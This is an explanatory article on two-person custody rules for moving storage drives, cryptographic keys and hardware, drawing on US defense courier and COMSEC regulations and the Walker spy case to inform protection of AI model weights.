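# Two-Person Chain of Custody for Moving Sensitive Storage Media and Hardware

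## What a chain of custody is and what a second person adds

A chain of custody is an unbroken, documented record of who held an object, when, where and in what condition. The idea is most familiar from criminal evidence, where a prosecutor has to show that the item in court is the one the police seized. The *chain of custody* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still reflects that use. It describes a process that tracks evidence by documenting each person who handled it and the date, time and purpose of each transfer.

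Governments, payment networks and certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites) often move secrets on physical objects, such as a drive, a smart card or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. A signed record alone gives such an object limited protection, because the person signing may be the thief, so these organizations add a second person. They usually follow two-person integrity, which means that no one may be alone with an item or able to reach it alone, and that both people must be authorized and able to recognize when something is done wrong.

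AI companies now hold a good candidate for the same treatment in model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, often an enormous amount, so anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. The files are also small enough to carry. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card.

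*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for Security Level 5, a proposed level of AI security meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It confines the most sensitive model weights to isolated networks, each in a single facility, and caps how much data can leave over a cable. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media, so even under rules this strict, someone will sometimes have to carry a drive out of the building.

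### One drive, from rack to shredder

Someone can steal a drive in transit, copy its contents and leave it in place, swap it for another drive, tamper with it, or lose it. Encryption makes theft and copying less useful to anyone without the key, but every step below is still necessary.

A drive's move starts at the rack, where a technician pulls the drive and writes down its serial number. Working alone, she could pull two drives and record one. She could also connect the drive to a laptop for an hour before packing it, and its serial number would still match the paperwork.

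Next she seals the drive in a tamper-evident bag, which is meant to show whether anyone has opened it. She enters the bag's number in the custody log, the signed record of transfers, serial numbers, seal numbers and inspections. Packing is the best time to swap the drive, because everyone who handles the sealed bag afterward checks the bag rather than the drive. A blank drive of the same make in a properly sealed bag will go unnoticed until someone at the destination opens the bag and reads the drive's label.

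At handover, a courier, a person authorized to carry protected material, signs for the bag and is answerable for it until a recipient signs. One danger is a gap between signatures. If the technician leaves the bag at a loading dock at noon and the courier signs at two, nobody is answerable for it during those two hours. An impostor with a convincing badge could also sign for it.

In transit, a courier can be robbed or leave the bag in a taxi. Long stops are a less obvious risk, because a night in a hotel gives the courier, or anyone who can get into the room, time to open the bag, copy or alter the drive, and close the bag again. Whether the next person can tell depends on the bag and on how carefully they inspect it.

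The recipient compares the bag number, the condition of the seal and the drive's serial number with the log. The log should arrive by a separate route, because a thief who can swap the bag can also swap a log taped to it. This step usually fails because the recipient is busy and signs without opening the bag, so an earlier substitution can go unnoticed for months.

After receipt, the drive goes into storage or to destruction. The threats in storage are slow, such as a safe that one person can open at night or an inventory that staff copy from last year's sheet without checking the drives. At the destruction stage, a technician can sign a certificate for a drive he took home, and no later inspection can show whether that drive was destroyed, because the metal fragments can't be matched to a serial number.

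A well-kept log eventually reveals theft, loss and most substitutions, because a count comes up short or a number doesn't match. Copying can go undetected because it leaves every count correct.

### Terms that overlap

Two-person integrity is an access rule. In US Navy practice, two authorized people must be constantly present while anyone handles the material, and the material is kept in a safe with two combination locks, with no one person knowing both combinations. The US Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* instruction applies the rule to all Top Secret keying material, which means cryptographic keys in physical or electronic form and the media that carry them. COMSEC is the US government's term for protecting cryptographic keys, devices and the traffic they secure.

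"Two-person control" has both a broad and a narrow meaning. NIST's *two-person control* entry requires continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect procedures. The US military uses the term more narrowly, for a stricter regime reserved for designated nuclear command and control material. Rules for the weapons themselves use related language. Department of Defense (DoD) nuclear weapons policy refers to a "two-person control team" that can give access to a weapon, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act on one. The Air Force allows exceptions when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. Sailors and historians often use "two-person control" for ordinary keys too, so a reader has to check which regime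 a document means.

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action before anyone can carry it out. Two managers in different cities can approve a shipment without ever seeing the drive. Their approval determines whether the drive may leave the building, but it doesn't control what a courier does with it in the van. NIST's *dual authorization* entry is stricter because it requires both people to be present and to act, which brings it close to two-person integrity.

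Split knowledge concerns the secret itself. ATIS's telecommunications glossary describes it as two or more parties holding key components that individually convey no knowledge of the resulting key. Cutting a key in half does not achieve this, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has to search only 2⁶⁴ possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. The payment card industry's security standard, in a copy that Securitm hosts, rules out simple halving. A sound method is to draw a random string R as long as the key K, give R to one person, and give the other K ⊕ R, the bit-by-bit combination of the two (each bit is 1 where K and R differ and 0 where they agree). Either string alone is random, but combining them in the same way returns K. The protection ends once the strings are combined, so the card standard also requires dual control, and no single person may carry out an operation on an unencrypted key.

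### Preventing, witnessing and confirming

A second person can prevent an act, witness it, or confirm the record of it. Organizations often set up only one of these safeguards and believe they have all three.

Prevention means the act requires something only the second person has, such as the other combination. It works even when that person isn't paying attention, as long as she doesn't share the combination.

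A witness must pay attention and know enough to recognize when someone is copying a drive. This is why the official definitions require each person to be able to detect an incorrect procedure. A guard who cannot tell a drive dock from a label printer adds little protection, because someone could copy a drive in front of them unnoticed.

Confirmation is a check on the paperwork in which one person reads out the serial number, the other compares it with the log, and both sign. This catches transposed digits and wrong drives, which are probably far more common than espionage. It also makes substitution harder, but does nothing to prevent copying. Confirmation is the easiest of the three to fake, because a colleague can add the second signature without seeing the drive, and an auditor couldn't tell from the log.

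### The Walker case

In the best-known failure of custody over keying material, almost nothing went missing. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union in 1967 or 1968 (accounts differ). He retired from the Navy in 1976, and his friend Jerry Whitworth, who did the same kind of work, kept up the supply. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985.

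A National Security Agency (NSA) history, released by ISCAP, the US panel that hears declassification appeals, describes the method. The ring mainly sold used keys for the KW-7, a cipher machine the Navy relied on heavily. Once a key expired, the responsible sailor had seventy-two hours to destroy it. Walker or Whitworth copied the key cards and then destroyed them as the rules required. The Soviets could use the copied keys, probably with a KW-7 that North Korea had captured aboard the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, to decrypt messages they had already recorded. How much they read is uncertain. A KGB defector spoke of over a million messages, while a later Russian source, who said he had led the work, described a staff of twenty-five and a low daily output.

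Whitworth's part shows that one trusted custodian could take the material away and copy it. According to the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (Boochever, 1988), he was custodian of keys for a number of ships while serving aboard the supply ship *Niagara Falls*. Later, at a naval air station in California, he photographed cryptographic material in the parking lot, inside a van the Soviets paid $10,000 toward.

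No inventory caught either man. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI in November 1984. Laura Heath, an Army major, studied the case in her 2005 master's thesis. She concluded that the Navy's auditing methods could not detect illicit copying even in theory, according to the abstract reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009).

The first official response was to enforce existing rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported in 1985 that the Navy had ordered strict enforcement of a rule requiring two people to be present when anyone destroyed secret documents. After the arrests, the Secretary of Defense also set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, whose findings suggest why the Navy's order was necessary. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), noted that destroying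 Top Secret information required a certificate signed by two witnesses, but that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced this requirement. The commission recommended a general policy against working alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored. It also proposed tighter control of copying, with one option being to require two people to be present.

The commission deliberately avoided tying its recommendations to pending prosecutions. But according to the NSA history, the most basic weakness the Walker case exposed was a lack of control over keys, and the case led to a 1988 decision to emphasize two-person control of them.

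Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, argued that the NSA's existing procedures would have protected the keys if everyone had followed them. Heath blamed the system's design, which she thought made a rogue insider effectively impossible to stop. Heath's case is stronger on copying, because a witness at the shredder would have seen genuine cards destroyed and signed an honest certificate after the photographs had already been taken. A second person would be in the room when the key could be copied only if the rule covered the key's whole life, including those seventy-two hours. Smith's point about compliance applies to that rule too, because the Navy already had a two-person rule for destruction and still had to order people to follow it.

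### How much protection a pair gives

Walker recruited his brother, his son and his best friend, Whitworth. If the Navy had paired Walker with Whitworth, both men would have been authorized and able to recognize a wrong act, so the pair would have met the formal requirements without providing any protection.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that one person fails on a given job, whether through carelessness or dishonesty. If the two people fail independently, the chance that both fail is p × p, or p². If their failures tend to coincide, with a correlation of ρ (0 for no connection, 1 for failures that always occur together), the chance becomes

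p² + ρp(1 − p).

The added term is the covariance of the two failures. It equals their correlation times p(1 − p), the variance of each yes-or-no failure event. The values below are illustrative and use p = 0.01; nobody has measured these rates for couriers.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | about 0.0002 | about 50 times |
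| 0.1 | about 0.0011 | about 9 times |
| 0.5 | about 0.005 | about 2 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | none |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be with independent people. Once one person has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. It is hard to offset this through better vetting alone, because at ρ = 0.1 each person would have to be about ten times as reliable to bring the joint risk back down to 0.0001.

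Whoever chooses the pair should look for reasons the two might fail together. If both report to the same manager, that manager can press both of them to skip the serial number check when the truck is late. Different reporting lines reduce this risk, and different employers reduce it further, since one company's deadline or corrupt supervisor then affects only one of them. Rotating the pairs also helps, because partners who have worked together for two years stop watching each other, and an outsider can learn from a fixed roster which two people to approach.

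The formula applies only to failures that need both people, but either person alone can leak the route. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the risk is 1.99 percent, nearly double that of a lone courier. This is a reason to tell both of them the route as late as possible.

Independent pairs are also hard to staff. A Navy veteran who commented on a blog post by Schneier (2005) remembered the two-person rules after Walker as "a scheduling nightmare", with everyone divided into two groups. This is only one person's recollection, but small sites will have the same problem. Four qualified people can form six pairs. If two work for one employer and two for another, only four of those pairs include both employers, and one resignation reduces that to two.

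## Courier rules for classified material, and when two people are required

The US government sorts classified information by the harm its release could do. Officials mark it Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Special access programs also restrict their material to people approved for that particular program. These markings largely decide how an object may travel. Most journeys require only one cleared, accountable person.

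Three Department of Defense documents contain most of the rules. *Defense Courier Operations (DCO)* (2011), which is DoD Instruction 5200.33, governs the military's courier network. The *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) covers special access material. DoD Manual 5200.01 covers classified material of all kinds, and the Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints the manual's volume on protection with the service's own additions.

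All three are in force. *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the Department of War's new name, still lists the courier instruction, last updated in 2017. A companion list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows no change to the special access manual since January 2025, but it does show a change to the general manual that month. The Air Force edition of the general manual, however, reprints the previous version, from 2020, so a sender should check details against the newer text.

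### How each level may travel

Under the general manual, hand-carrying classified material is a last resort. The information must be missing at the destination, a mission or contract must require it there, secure electronic transmission must be unavailable, and an authorized official must approve the trip. The special access manual also ranks secure networks first and couriers second. The draft SL5 standard instead favors physical media for large files, so an AI company that followed it would depend on couriers for files that a defense agency would normally try to send over a network.

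Top Secret material can be physically moved in fewer ways than material at lower classification levels. One cleared person can hand it directly to another. It can go by defense courier or another authorized government service, such as the State Department's diplomatic couriers. Cleared government personnel can also carry it by land or on a commercial flight if an official has specifically designated them, and cleared contractor employees can do so within the United States and its territories. It cannot go by mail or commercial freight.

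Secret material may be sent by all of those routes and several more. Within the United States, the sender can use registered mail, Postal Service express mail or, with the agency's permission, the overnight company that holds the government's delivery contract. That company must be American-owned and track the package. The sender has to make sure someone will be there to sign, and confirm afterward that the package arrived. Nobody may waive the signature or leave the package in a street collection box. Cleared freight carriers can also take Secret material when other methods are impractical. Some Confidential material can go by first-class mail.

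A Secret drive can therefore cross the country with no cleared person beside it. That would be too little protection for a drive worth a billion dollars to a thief, so a company can't simply adopt "the government standard" for its own drives without first deciding which level of protection their contents need.

Special access programs are stricter about the same routes. Under the Department of Defense's manual, Secret material can go by registered mail only within the contiguous United States and only with a program security official's approval. Parcels sent by an approved contract carrier may leave only from Monday to Thursday, and the sender must check the delivery date so that the package doesn't sit in a depot over a weekend or holiday. The sender must not tell an express company that the contents are classified. Top Secret program material must go by courier, the defense courier network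 or another method the security official has approved in writing.

### The defense courier network

US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which moves people and cargo for the military, runs a worldwide network of couriers and courier stations. Its *Cargo Routing and Movement* (2026) rules still send Top Secret shipments that need an escort through this network, under the 2011 instruction.

Almost any sensitive material that must stay in continuous US custody qualifies for courier transport, including Top Secret information, intelligence material and cryptographic keys, which also have their own rules. Couriers refuse explosives, liquids, cash, personal property and hazardous goods, including some batteries, so a shipper would have to check what is inside a server before offering it. Shippers must arrange in advance to send anything that weighs over 300 pounds or whose length, width and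 height add up to more than 90 inches. A full-height server rack would exceed that size limit, since it is about 79 inches tall, 24 inches wide and at least 36 inches deep, for a total of about 139 inches or more.

The sender needs an account before a courier will accept anything. Each account names at least two people who may send and receive material, with a sample signature for each, and an official certifies that they have the right clearance and a need to know. Contractors may open an account only if their government contract provides for it, which the government's contracting office confirms on a security form or in a letter. An AI company without such a contract can't use the courier network, however sensitive its model weights are. Companies that hold classified information must also follow Part 117 of Title 32 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which replaced the contractor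 manual that the courier instruction cites.

The couriers are mostly mid-ranking service members. A candidate must be a US citizen, be able to lift 50 pounds, hold or be eligible for a Top Secret clearance based on an investigation within the past five years, and be eligible for access to compartmented intelligence. A court-martial or lesser military punishment in the past five years disqualifies a candidate. The instruction bars service members married to each other from working at the same station at the same time, citing the nature of the job and the small size of the stations. The rule also removes one obvious reason for two couriers to fail together.

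At pickup, the sender's representative shows photo identification and signs a receipt. The courier checks the shipment data, signs to accept custody and keeps the copy with the original signatures. Custody passes directly from the sender to the courier, so there should be no gap like the one at a loading dock.

A truck carrying classified material must have a cargo box with metal walls of at least 16 gauge, about a sixteenth of an inch of steel, and doors that take two locks. A van must have either steel mesh between the cargo and the passengers or a steel cage, fixed to the vehicle, that holds the cargo. Every vehicle carries a radio or phone and a hidden or remote device that can disable it, and it should look like other local traffic. Couriers normally travel unarmed in peacetime. If a shipment needs an armed escort, the sender or recipient has to arrange and pay for one.

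Guards at bases and cargo terminals may look at the outside of a courier package and let a dog sniff it for drugs or explosives. Once the courier shows credentials and shipping papers, the guards may not X-ray or open it. This exemption keeps classified material from people who have no need to see it, but guards also won't catch an extra drive inside a legitimate package. Someone therefore has to check the contents before the package is wrapped.

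The material stays overnight in facilities that the Defense Intelligence Agency has accredited. At the destination, the courier hands it over only to someone named on the recipient's account. That person shows photo identification and signs a manifest listing each package, and the courier compares the signature with the sample before releasing the packages. An impostor would need to look like a listed employee and forge that person's signature, which is harder than wearing a convincing badge, but these checks don't stop a listed employee from stealing the material.

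USTRANSCOM can also ask a traveler to act as courier. Station chiefs may designate cleared service members on active duty, or government civilians above a minimum grade, who are already flying on official business. A traveler who carries a package in the cabin needs a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence. If the package is in the hold, a Secret clearance is enough, because the traveler can't reach it. Full-time couriers then watch the cargo bay on the ground from when its doors open until they close and the aircraft begins to taxi. Such flights must be nonstop unless full-time couriers are waiting at every intermediate airport.

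### When the rules require two people

In the courier instruction, the Department of Defense uses "two-person control" in the narrow military sense, for nuclear material that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has designated. A Top Secret storage drive with no nuclear role doesn't qualify. A station might still send two couriers on a long road trip or to lift a heavy box, but the instruction doesn't require it, so a shipper who wants two people has to ask for them.

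The same instruction also requires every account to name at least two people who can send and receive, but either can do so alone, so the second is a backup. It requires USTRANSCOM to designate at least two couriers when a designated traveler would have packages both in the cabin and in the hold, probably because one person can't stay with a bag in the cabin while dealing with a problem in the hold.

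The special access manual requires two-person integrity for carrying Top Secret special access material, so neither courier may be alone with it. For Secret material and below, one courier is enough. A Top Secret drive may therefore need one courier or two, depending on whether its contents belong to a special access program.

The program security officer or program security manager can waive the second courier, but only for a particular case, and must document each waiver. It makes sense for these officials to decide, because the person waiting for the drive is the one most tempted to skip the second courier. The documentation matters just as much, because people can neglect a two-person rule, as the Navy found in the Walker case. An inspector can count the written waivers and see whether a program grants them so often, such as every week, that it is using one courier as its normal practice.

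At every level of classification, the manual also requires planners to provide more couriers and overnight storage if one person probably can't stay vigilant for the whole trip. If each courier needs eight hours of sleep in every 24, each can watch for 16. Two couriers can take turns so that one is always awake, but keeping two awake at all times takes 48 hours of watching a day, and two couriers can supply only 32. Two-person integrity on a trip without approved overnight storage therefore needs at least three couriers, and three have no spare hours if one falls ill.

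When two couriers stop for gas on a short trip, one can't stay in the car with the drive while the other buys coffee. Either both stay, or both go in and take the drive with them. They will be tempted to break this rule at every stop, and nobody else is there to see it.

A single courier may carry material that the program doesn't track item by item on some local trips. The courier uses a locked pouch as the outer wrapping and keeps the key somewhere else. A tag on the pouch gives the courier's name, organization and telephone number so that anyone who finds it can return it. The organization in charge of the program decides how far a local trip can extend.

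### Wrapping and courier papers

Classified material travels inside two sealed, opaque layers, whether one person carries it or two. The special access manual adopts this method from the general manual. The inner layer shows the classification, any special handling instructions and both addresses. The outer layer shows only the addresses, with nothing to suggest that the contents are classified, so a thief can't pick it out from other parcels. The sender addresses the outer layer to an organization instead of a person. A mailroom clerk who opens the outer layer by mistake sees the marking on the inner one and knows to stop.

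Both layers must be strong enough to prevent accidental exposure and make tampering easier to spot. But wrapping alone is a poor way to detect tampering, and specially made seals and bags work better.

The shell of a piece of equipment can sometimes serve as wrapping. If a classified part inside the equipment is accessible, the shell can count as the inner layer, provided that it reveals nothing classified. If the part is out of reach inside a bulky machine, the shell alone may be enough. For a server with drives that slide out of the front, the chassis would be the inner layer at most, so the sender would have to wrap the whole machine. When someone carries the material by hand, a locked briefcase or heavy pouch can be the outer layer.

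Couriers also need written authorization to carry the material. DD Form 2501, a card for regular couriers, is valid for at most two years. Special access couriers without a card get a letter for the trip, which they sign. It lists the route, the planned stops, each courier's role, an unclassified description of the contents and the emergency contacts. Couriers flying with special access material always need a letter, even if they have a card. The card or letter shows that the courier is authorized, but not that the bag contains the right drive.

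Before leaving, special access couriers share their itinerary with the security officers at both ends. They normally need clearance for the program itself, and they need permission to use public transportation or a ride-hailing service. Under the general manual, all couriers must keep to the approved schedule and never leave the material unattended. For overnight stops, they must arrange storage at a military facility, an embassy or a cleared contractor's site, and they may not use hotel safes.

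The courier carries an inventory of the material and leaves a copy at the office, because a courier who loses or empties the bag will probably lose the list as well.

### What a transportation plan contains

Special access material can't leave until a program security official has approved a transportation plan. For local or regular transfers, the site's standing procedures can cover the details. Heavy equipment and large quantities of documents need a fuller plan, approved early enough to allow time for changes.

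The Department of Defense's manual requires such a plan to name one person, already cleared for the program, who handles all questions about the move. The plan ranks the transport options, such as government truck, government aircraft and commercial freight, and includes an inventory of the items being moved. It must preserve an unbroken chain of custody from origin to destination and comply with transportation law. It also arranges support from counterintelligence staff, who look for foreign spies.

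The most useful part is probably the section on emergencies. Planners must describe what happens if, for example, the truck makes an unexpected stop, and list the names and contact details of the people responsible. If the truck breaks down at night, the driver can then call a named person who has already decided where it can go and who will stay with it, rather than calling a repair shop and letting an unvetted mechanic spend an hour around the cargo.

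### Loads too large for a courier

A rack of servers has to go by truck, and military shippers can buy extra security for it through the Transportation Protective Service program. In a constant-surveillance service, a qualified representative of the carrier stays with the shipment. The representative must be a US citizen employed by the carrier or a freight terminal, be assigned by management to watch the vehicle, and know that the load is sensitive. Under the general manual, this service can be used for Confidential material. For Secret loads, the carrier must have a government security clearance and provide a "protective security service." Neither service is approved for Top Secret material.

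A dual-driver service puts two drivers on the truck, so one can stay with it while the other eats or uses a restroom, and they can take turns driving. Federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before ten hours off duty. On a trip of 2,000 miles at an average of 50 miles per hour, a lone driver needs 40 hours of driving and three long breaks, so the truck spends 30 hours parked. Two drivers can avoid nearly all of that. Since a parked truck is much easier to break into than a moving one, shorter stops may improve security more than having a second person to watch the truck.

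Two drivers do not provide two-person integrity. Only one is on watch while the other sleeps. They usually work for the same company, which makes their failures more likely to coincide, and neither may know enough about servers to notice when someone removes a drive. The drivers guard the truck, so the shipper has to protect the contents separately, and can start by locking the trailer and giving the drivers no key.

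The general manual uses the same idea for air shipments. On a direct flight, the defense courier network may replace the courier on board with a specialized container. The container must be built so that forced entry leaves visible signs, and it must have a high-security padlock and an electronic seal that would reveal a break-in that leaves no obvious damage. A courier still takes the container to the aircraft, watches the loading, and meets it at the destination. The network also needs a procedure for protecting the container if the flight diverts to another airport. A sealed container in a hold that nobody can reach for six hours may well be safer than one beside a tired courier, but only if someone inspects the seal carefully on arrival.

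A carrier's accident record also belongs in the security decision, because a crash can scatter drives across a highway and bring police, firefighters and tow-truck crews into contact with them. About a decade ago, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Department lacked enough reliable information to judge the safety of individual carriers in the protective program. The department agreed to improve how it analyzes and investigates incidents. It rejected a recommendation on reviewing safety violations, arguing that it did not own the data and that the data did not separate protected shipments from ordinary ones. GAO stood by the recommendation. Its finding concerned road safety and is not evidence that drivers stole or tampered with cargo.

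### Crossing a border

Foreign officials may not recognize a courier's authority. Defense couriers deliver only where they have reasonable assurance that these officials won't search or seize the material. Otherwise, USTRANSCOM may need to use the State Department's diplomatic couriers. Special access material normally has to leave the country in a diplomatic pouch, and hand-carrying it requires approval from the office that oversees the program.

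Someone hand-carrying other classified material may be searched, even when returning to the United States. Under the general manual, the courier shows the authorization and asks for the senior officer. If that officer insists on seeing inside, they open the package away from the public, and the courier shows only enough to prove that it contains nothing else. The courier then asks the officer to reseal and sign it. The security officer who sent the package and the recipient both get a written account. The signature and written account keep the chain of custody intact despite the broken seal, but they would not if an official had been alone with a drive for ten minutes.

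A transfer to another government requires one more handover, and the United States keeps control of the material until the other government's designated representative accepts it. Treaties with Britain and Australia let some defense equipment move without an export license, but both governments still have to approve the route. Under those treaties, a freight company needs a security clearance and suitable storage only if it handles classified equipment.

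### People and proof for each route

Proof-of-delivery requirements vary as much as the number of people required. For ordinary military freight, USTRANSCOM defines proof of delivery as the carrier's record of when a shipment arrived and when the recipient accepted it, with a signature and a legible printed name. Contracts may require carriers to supply this record, so a shipper should check that theirs does. The recipient still has to inventory the contents, because the record can show who accepted a crate and when, but not whether the right drives were inside.

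| Material | Mode | Number of people | Proof of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated nuclear command and control material | Defense courier | At least two, under two-person control | Signed manifest, plus any special nuclear procedures |
| Top Secret | Defense courier | No general requirement for two | Manifest signed by a listed recipient, whose signature the courier checks |
| Top Secret | Authorized hand-carrying | No general requirement for two | Receipt from the recipient's security officer |
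| Top Secret special access | Program courier | Two, unless a security official documents an exception | Receipt and entry in the program's tracking system |
| Secret special access | Program courier | One, with more for trips too long for one person | Receipt as the courier's instructions require |
| Secret | Registered, express or approved overnight delivery | No escort | Recipient's signature; for overnight delivery, the sender also confirms arrival |
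| Secret, too large to carry | Cleared carrier with protective security service | Depends on the service; two drivers if the shipper orders dual drivers | Carrier's record with the recipient's signature and printed name |
| Confidential, too large to carry | Carrier with constant surveillance | At least one person attending the shipment | Carrier's record with the recipient's signature and printed name |

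## How cryptographic keys and devices are moved

One cleared person may carry a Top Secret document to another base, but a person carrying a Top Secret cryptographic key normally needs a companion. A stolen document reveals only its own contents, while a copied key can reveal every message its users encrypt with it, including messages an eavesdropper recorded months ago and messages not yet written. The exposure lasts until the users change the key, and they have no reason to change it early because the original is still in the safe. John Walker, for example, sold the Soviets copies of keys that the Navy believed it had safely destroyed.

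The harm from copying a key depends on what the key is for. Some modern systems create a new key for every session, so a thief who copies the long-term key can't decrypt recordings of past sessions. Someone who copies a signing key can forge signatures until everyone stops trusting that key.

COMSEC rules limit the damage from a compromised key by keeping each key in use for only a short time, sending out only a few at once, and destroying them soon after use. For the most sensitive keys, the rules also require two people to be present whenever anyone could access the key.

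### A Top Secret key from issue to destruction

The US military sends many keys electronically, but it also issues physical ones. Physical keys may be on paper, on tape in a plastic canister from which the user pulls one segment at a time, or in a fill device, which is portable and loads keys into cipher machines. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) covers all of these. Each unit that holds keys has an account manager, who receives and issues them, and at least one alternate.

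Account managers give users only a small supply of keys at a time. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) normally limited users to a month's supply and let them collect the next month's no more than 10 working days before it took effect. The Navy also limits each package to four editions of keys that change at least quarterly, or two editions of keys that change once or twice a year. An edition is the key for one period between changes. A lost package therefore exposes at most four months of traffic if the keys change monthly, or two years if they change yearly. If a unit needs more, the sender splits the order and staggers the shipments so that they are unlikely to end up together.

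Before packing a key, the sender removes any marking that shows whether it is in force. The sender then wraps the key in two opaque layers, as with other classified material, and marks the inner layer to show that only the account manager may open it. A key and the device that uses it travel in separate packages unless the design makes that impossible. An encrypted key also travels separately from the key that decrypts it.

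Top Secret and Secret keys move between accounts with the same couriers as other Top Secret material, and Secret keys can't go by registered mail. Cleared couriers designated by an organization must carry a Top Secret key in pairs. The defense courier network and the State Department's couriers need no second person, so the two-person rule doesn't apply on what is probably the longest part of the trip. There, the wrapping and the recipient's inspection have to substitute for the second person. The rule applies again at the counter, where two people must collect the package if the account handles Top Secret keys.

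One of the two people at the counter can be a cleared colleague who isn't authorized to handle the contents, as long as the package stays sealed. This makes pairs easier to staff, but someone else has to be present to open the package or sign for what is inside.

On commercial flights, the Navy lets airport staff X-ray a protectively packaged key in the courier's presence. If a delay leaves a courier without approved storage, the courier may keep the key in a hotel room overnight, but must first try to get a room on a base and reach a security officer. The courier must keep continuous control of the key.

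Once the package arrives, two authorized people keep each other and the key in view whenever anyone handles it, and both stay present while an unencrypted Top Secret key is loaded into a machine. If the key can't be extracted from the machine afterward, two people don't have to guard it. If the key can be extracted, the unit may keep two people in the room, lock the machine behind a steel cage or bars with two locks, or monitor it with a camera whose feed someone watches constantly. The camera is the weakest of these options because a person watching a screen can see someone extract a key but can't stop it.

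### Two locks and two combinations

Between uses, the key goes into storage that one person can't open alone. A vault with one combination lock can contain a safe with another, or a single electronic lock can require two combinations. The manager might know one combination and the alternate manager the other. When the combinations change, the Navy doesn't let one person set or test both new ones. They change at least every two years, after a repair, and when someone who knows a combination leaves. If one person learns both, the unit changes them, counts everything in the safe and reports the incident.

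A lock's settings can also determine whether it provides two-person integrity. USAREUR's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Custodian Guide* (1997), written for the US Army in Europe, describes an electronic lock with a two-person mode, in which both people must enter their combinations within 40 seconds. In the same lock's supervisor mode, a supervisor enters one combination in the morning, and anyone with the second can then open the safe until the supervisor enters the first again in the evening. Supervisor mode involves two people but doesn't provide two-person integrity, because one person can reach the contents alone for most of the day.

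Emergency planning creates another weak point, because every unit needs a record of its combinations in case the manager and the alternate are both away when a fire starts. The Navy has staff wrap each combination in foil, seal it in its own envelope and inspect the envelopes at least monthly. But it lets them keep all the envelopes in one container with a single lock. Someone with access to that container could take both combinations and open the two-lock safe alone, and the unit might not notice the torn envelopes for up to a month.

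Nearly all of these rules apply only to Top Secret keys. For keys classified Secret and below, the Navy leaves two-person integrity to local policy, and it exempts tactical units in the field and some deployed staff. Where the rule applies, any lapse must be reported, even if the key is still in place. This is the right standard because a person can copy a key in a minute and put it back.

A sealed package can also replace the second person on a short trip. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1995) let one cleared person carry a Top Secret key locally if it was in protective packaging made to the NSA's standards. On delivery, a second person had to inspect the package for tampering and write the result on the receipt, so the protection depended on a careful inspection.

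### Destroying a used key

Two cleared people must destroy a physical key, normally within 12 hours after its period of use ends. In Walker's time, the limit was 72 hours. A unit closed for a long holiday, however, can wait until the next working day, and users of some offline systems can keep a key for up to 72 hours to read late messages. Expired segments can also stay in a canister until someone next opens it to remove a current one. The shorter deadline gives a dishonest sailor less time with an expired key, but still plenty of time to copy it.

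The two people are there to make sure that the right item goes into the machine and is completely destroyed. The U.S. Air Force's 1995 rules required both to check the machine and the area around it for leftover pieces before signing. A signature given in advance does not show that the signer witnessed the destruction.

For electronic keys, the Navy sometimes lets a log replace the witness. One account manager can delete a key from the central management system, because the system records who did it. Some fill devices keep a similar record, which staff review afterward. If a fill device doesn't, two people must watch the deletion. A deletion log costs less than a witness and doesn't depend on anyone's attention during the deletion, but it can't show whether someone had already copied the key elsewhere.

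### Why the device can travel by mail

A cipher machine is much less sensitive when it holds no key. The US government classes many of these machines as controlled cryptographic items, which means they are unclassified but the government still tracks them, usually by serial number. People whose duties require them to handle an unkeyed item can do so without a security clearance, though access is normally limited to US citizens.

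An unkeyed item needs only one opaque wrapper, and none of the steps below requires two people. The item can go by registered mail, or within the United States by a commercial carrier that tracks packages and can report the last known location of a lost one within 24 hours. The sender must tell the recipient within 24 hours what is coming and how. If the item hasn't arrived five working days after the expected date, the recipient contacts the sender, who starts a trace. If the trace fails, they treat the item as lost and report it.

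A machine takes on the classification of the key loaded into it, so the Navy allows keyed machines to be shipped only if the key can't be removed. The same principle applies to storage. A June 2026 Defense Department checklist, reprinted in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), requires keyed equipment to be kept in an approved safe, vault or secure room, or watched by a cleared person. Otherwise, staff must remove the key and store it in an approved safe or a different room.

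Many newer machines work only with a small removable token, a PIN or a password, which must not be shipped in the same package as the machine. The Navy's rule for couriers is looser, allowing one person to carry both a keyed machine and its token if they are in different packages. This helps if the courier loses one package, but a robber who takes both gets a working machine.

A copied key is a more serious loss than a stolen machine. The owner of a stolen machine can buy another and keep the keys secret, but a thief who copies a key may already have a machine to use it with, as the Soviets probably did after the capture of the *Pueblo*. It therefore makes sense to assign the second person to the key.

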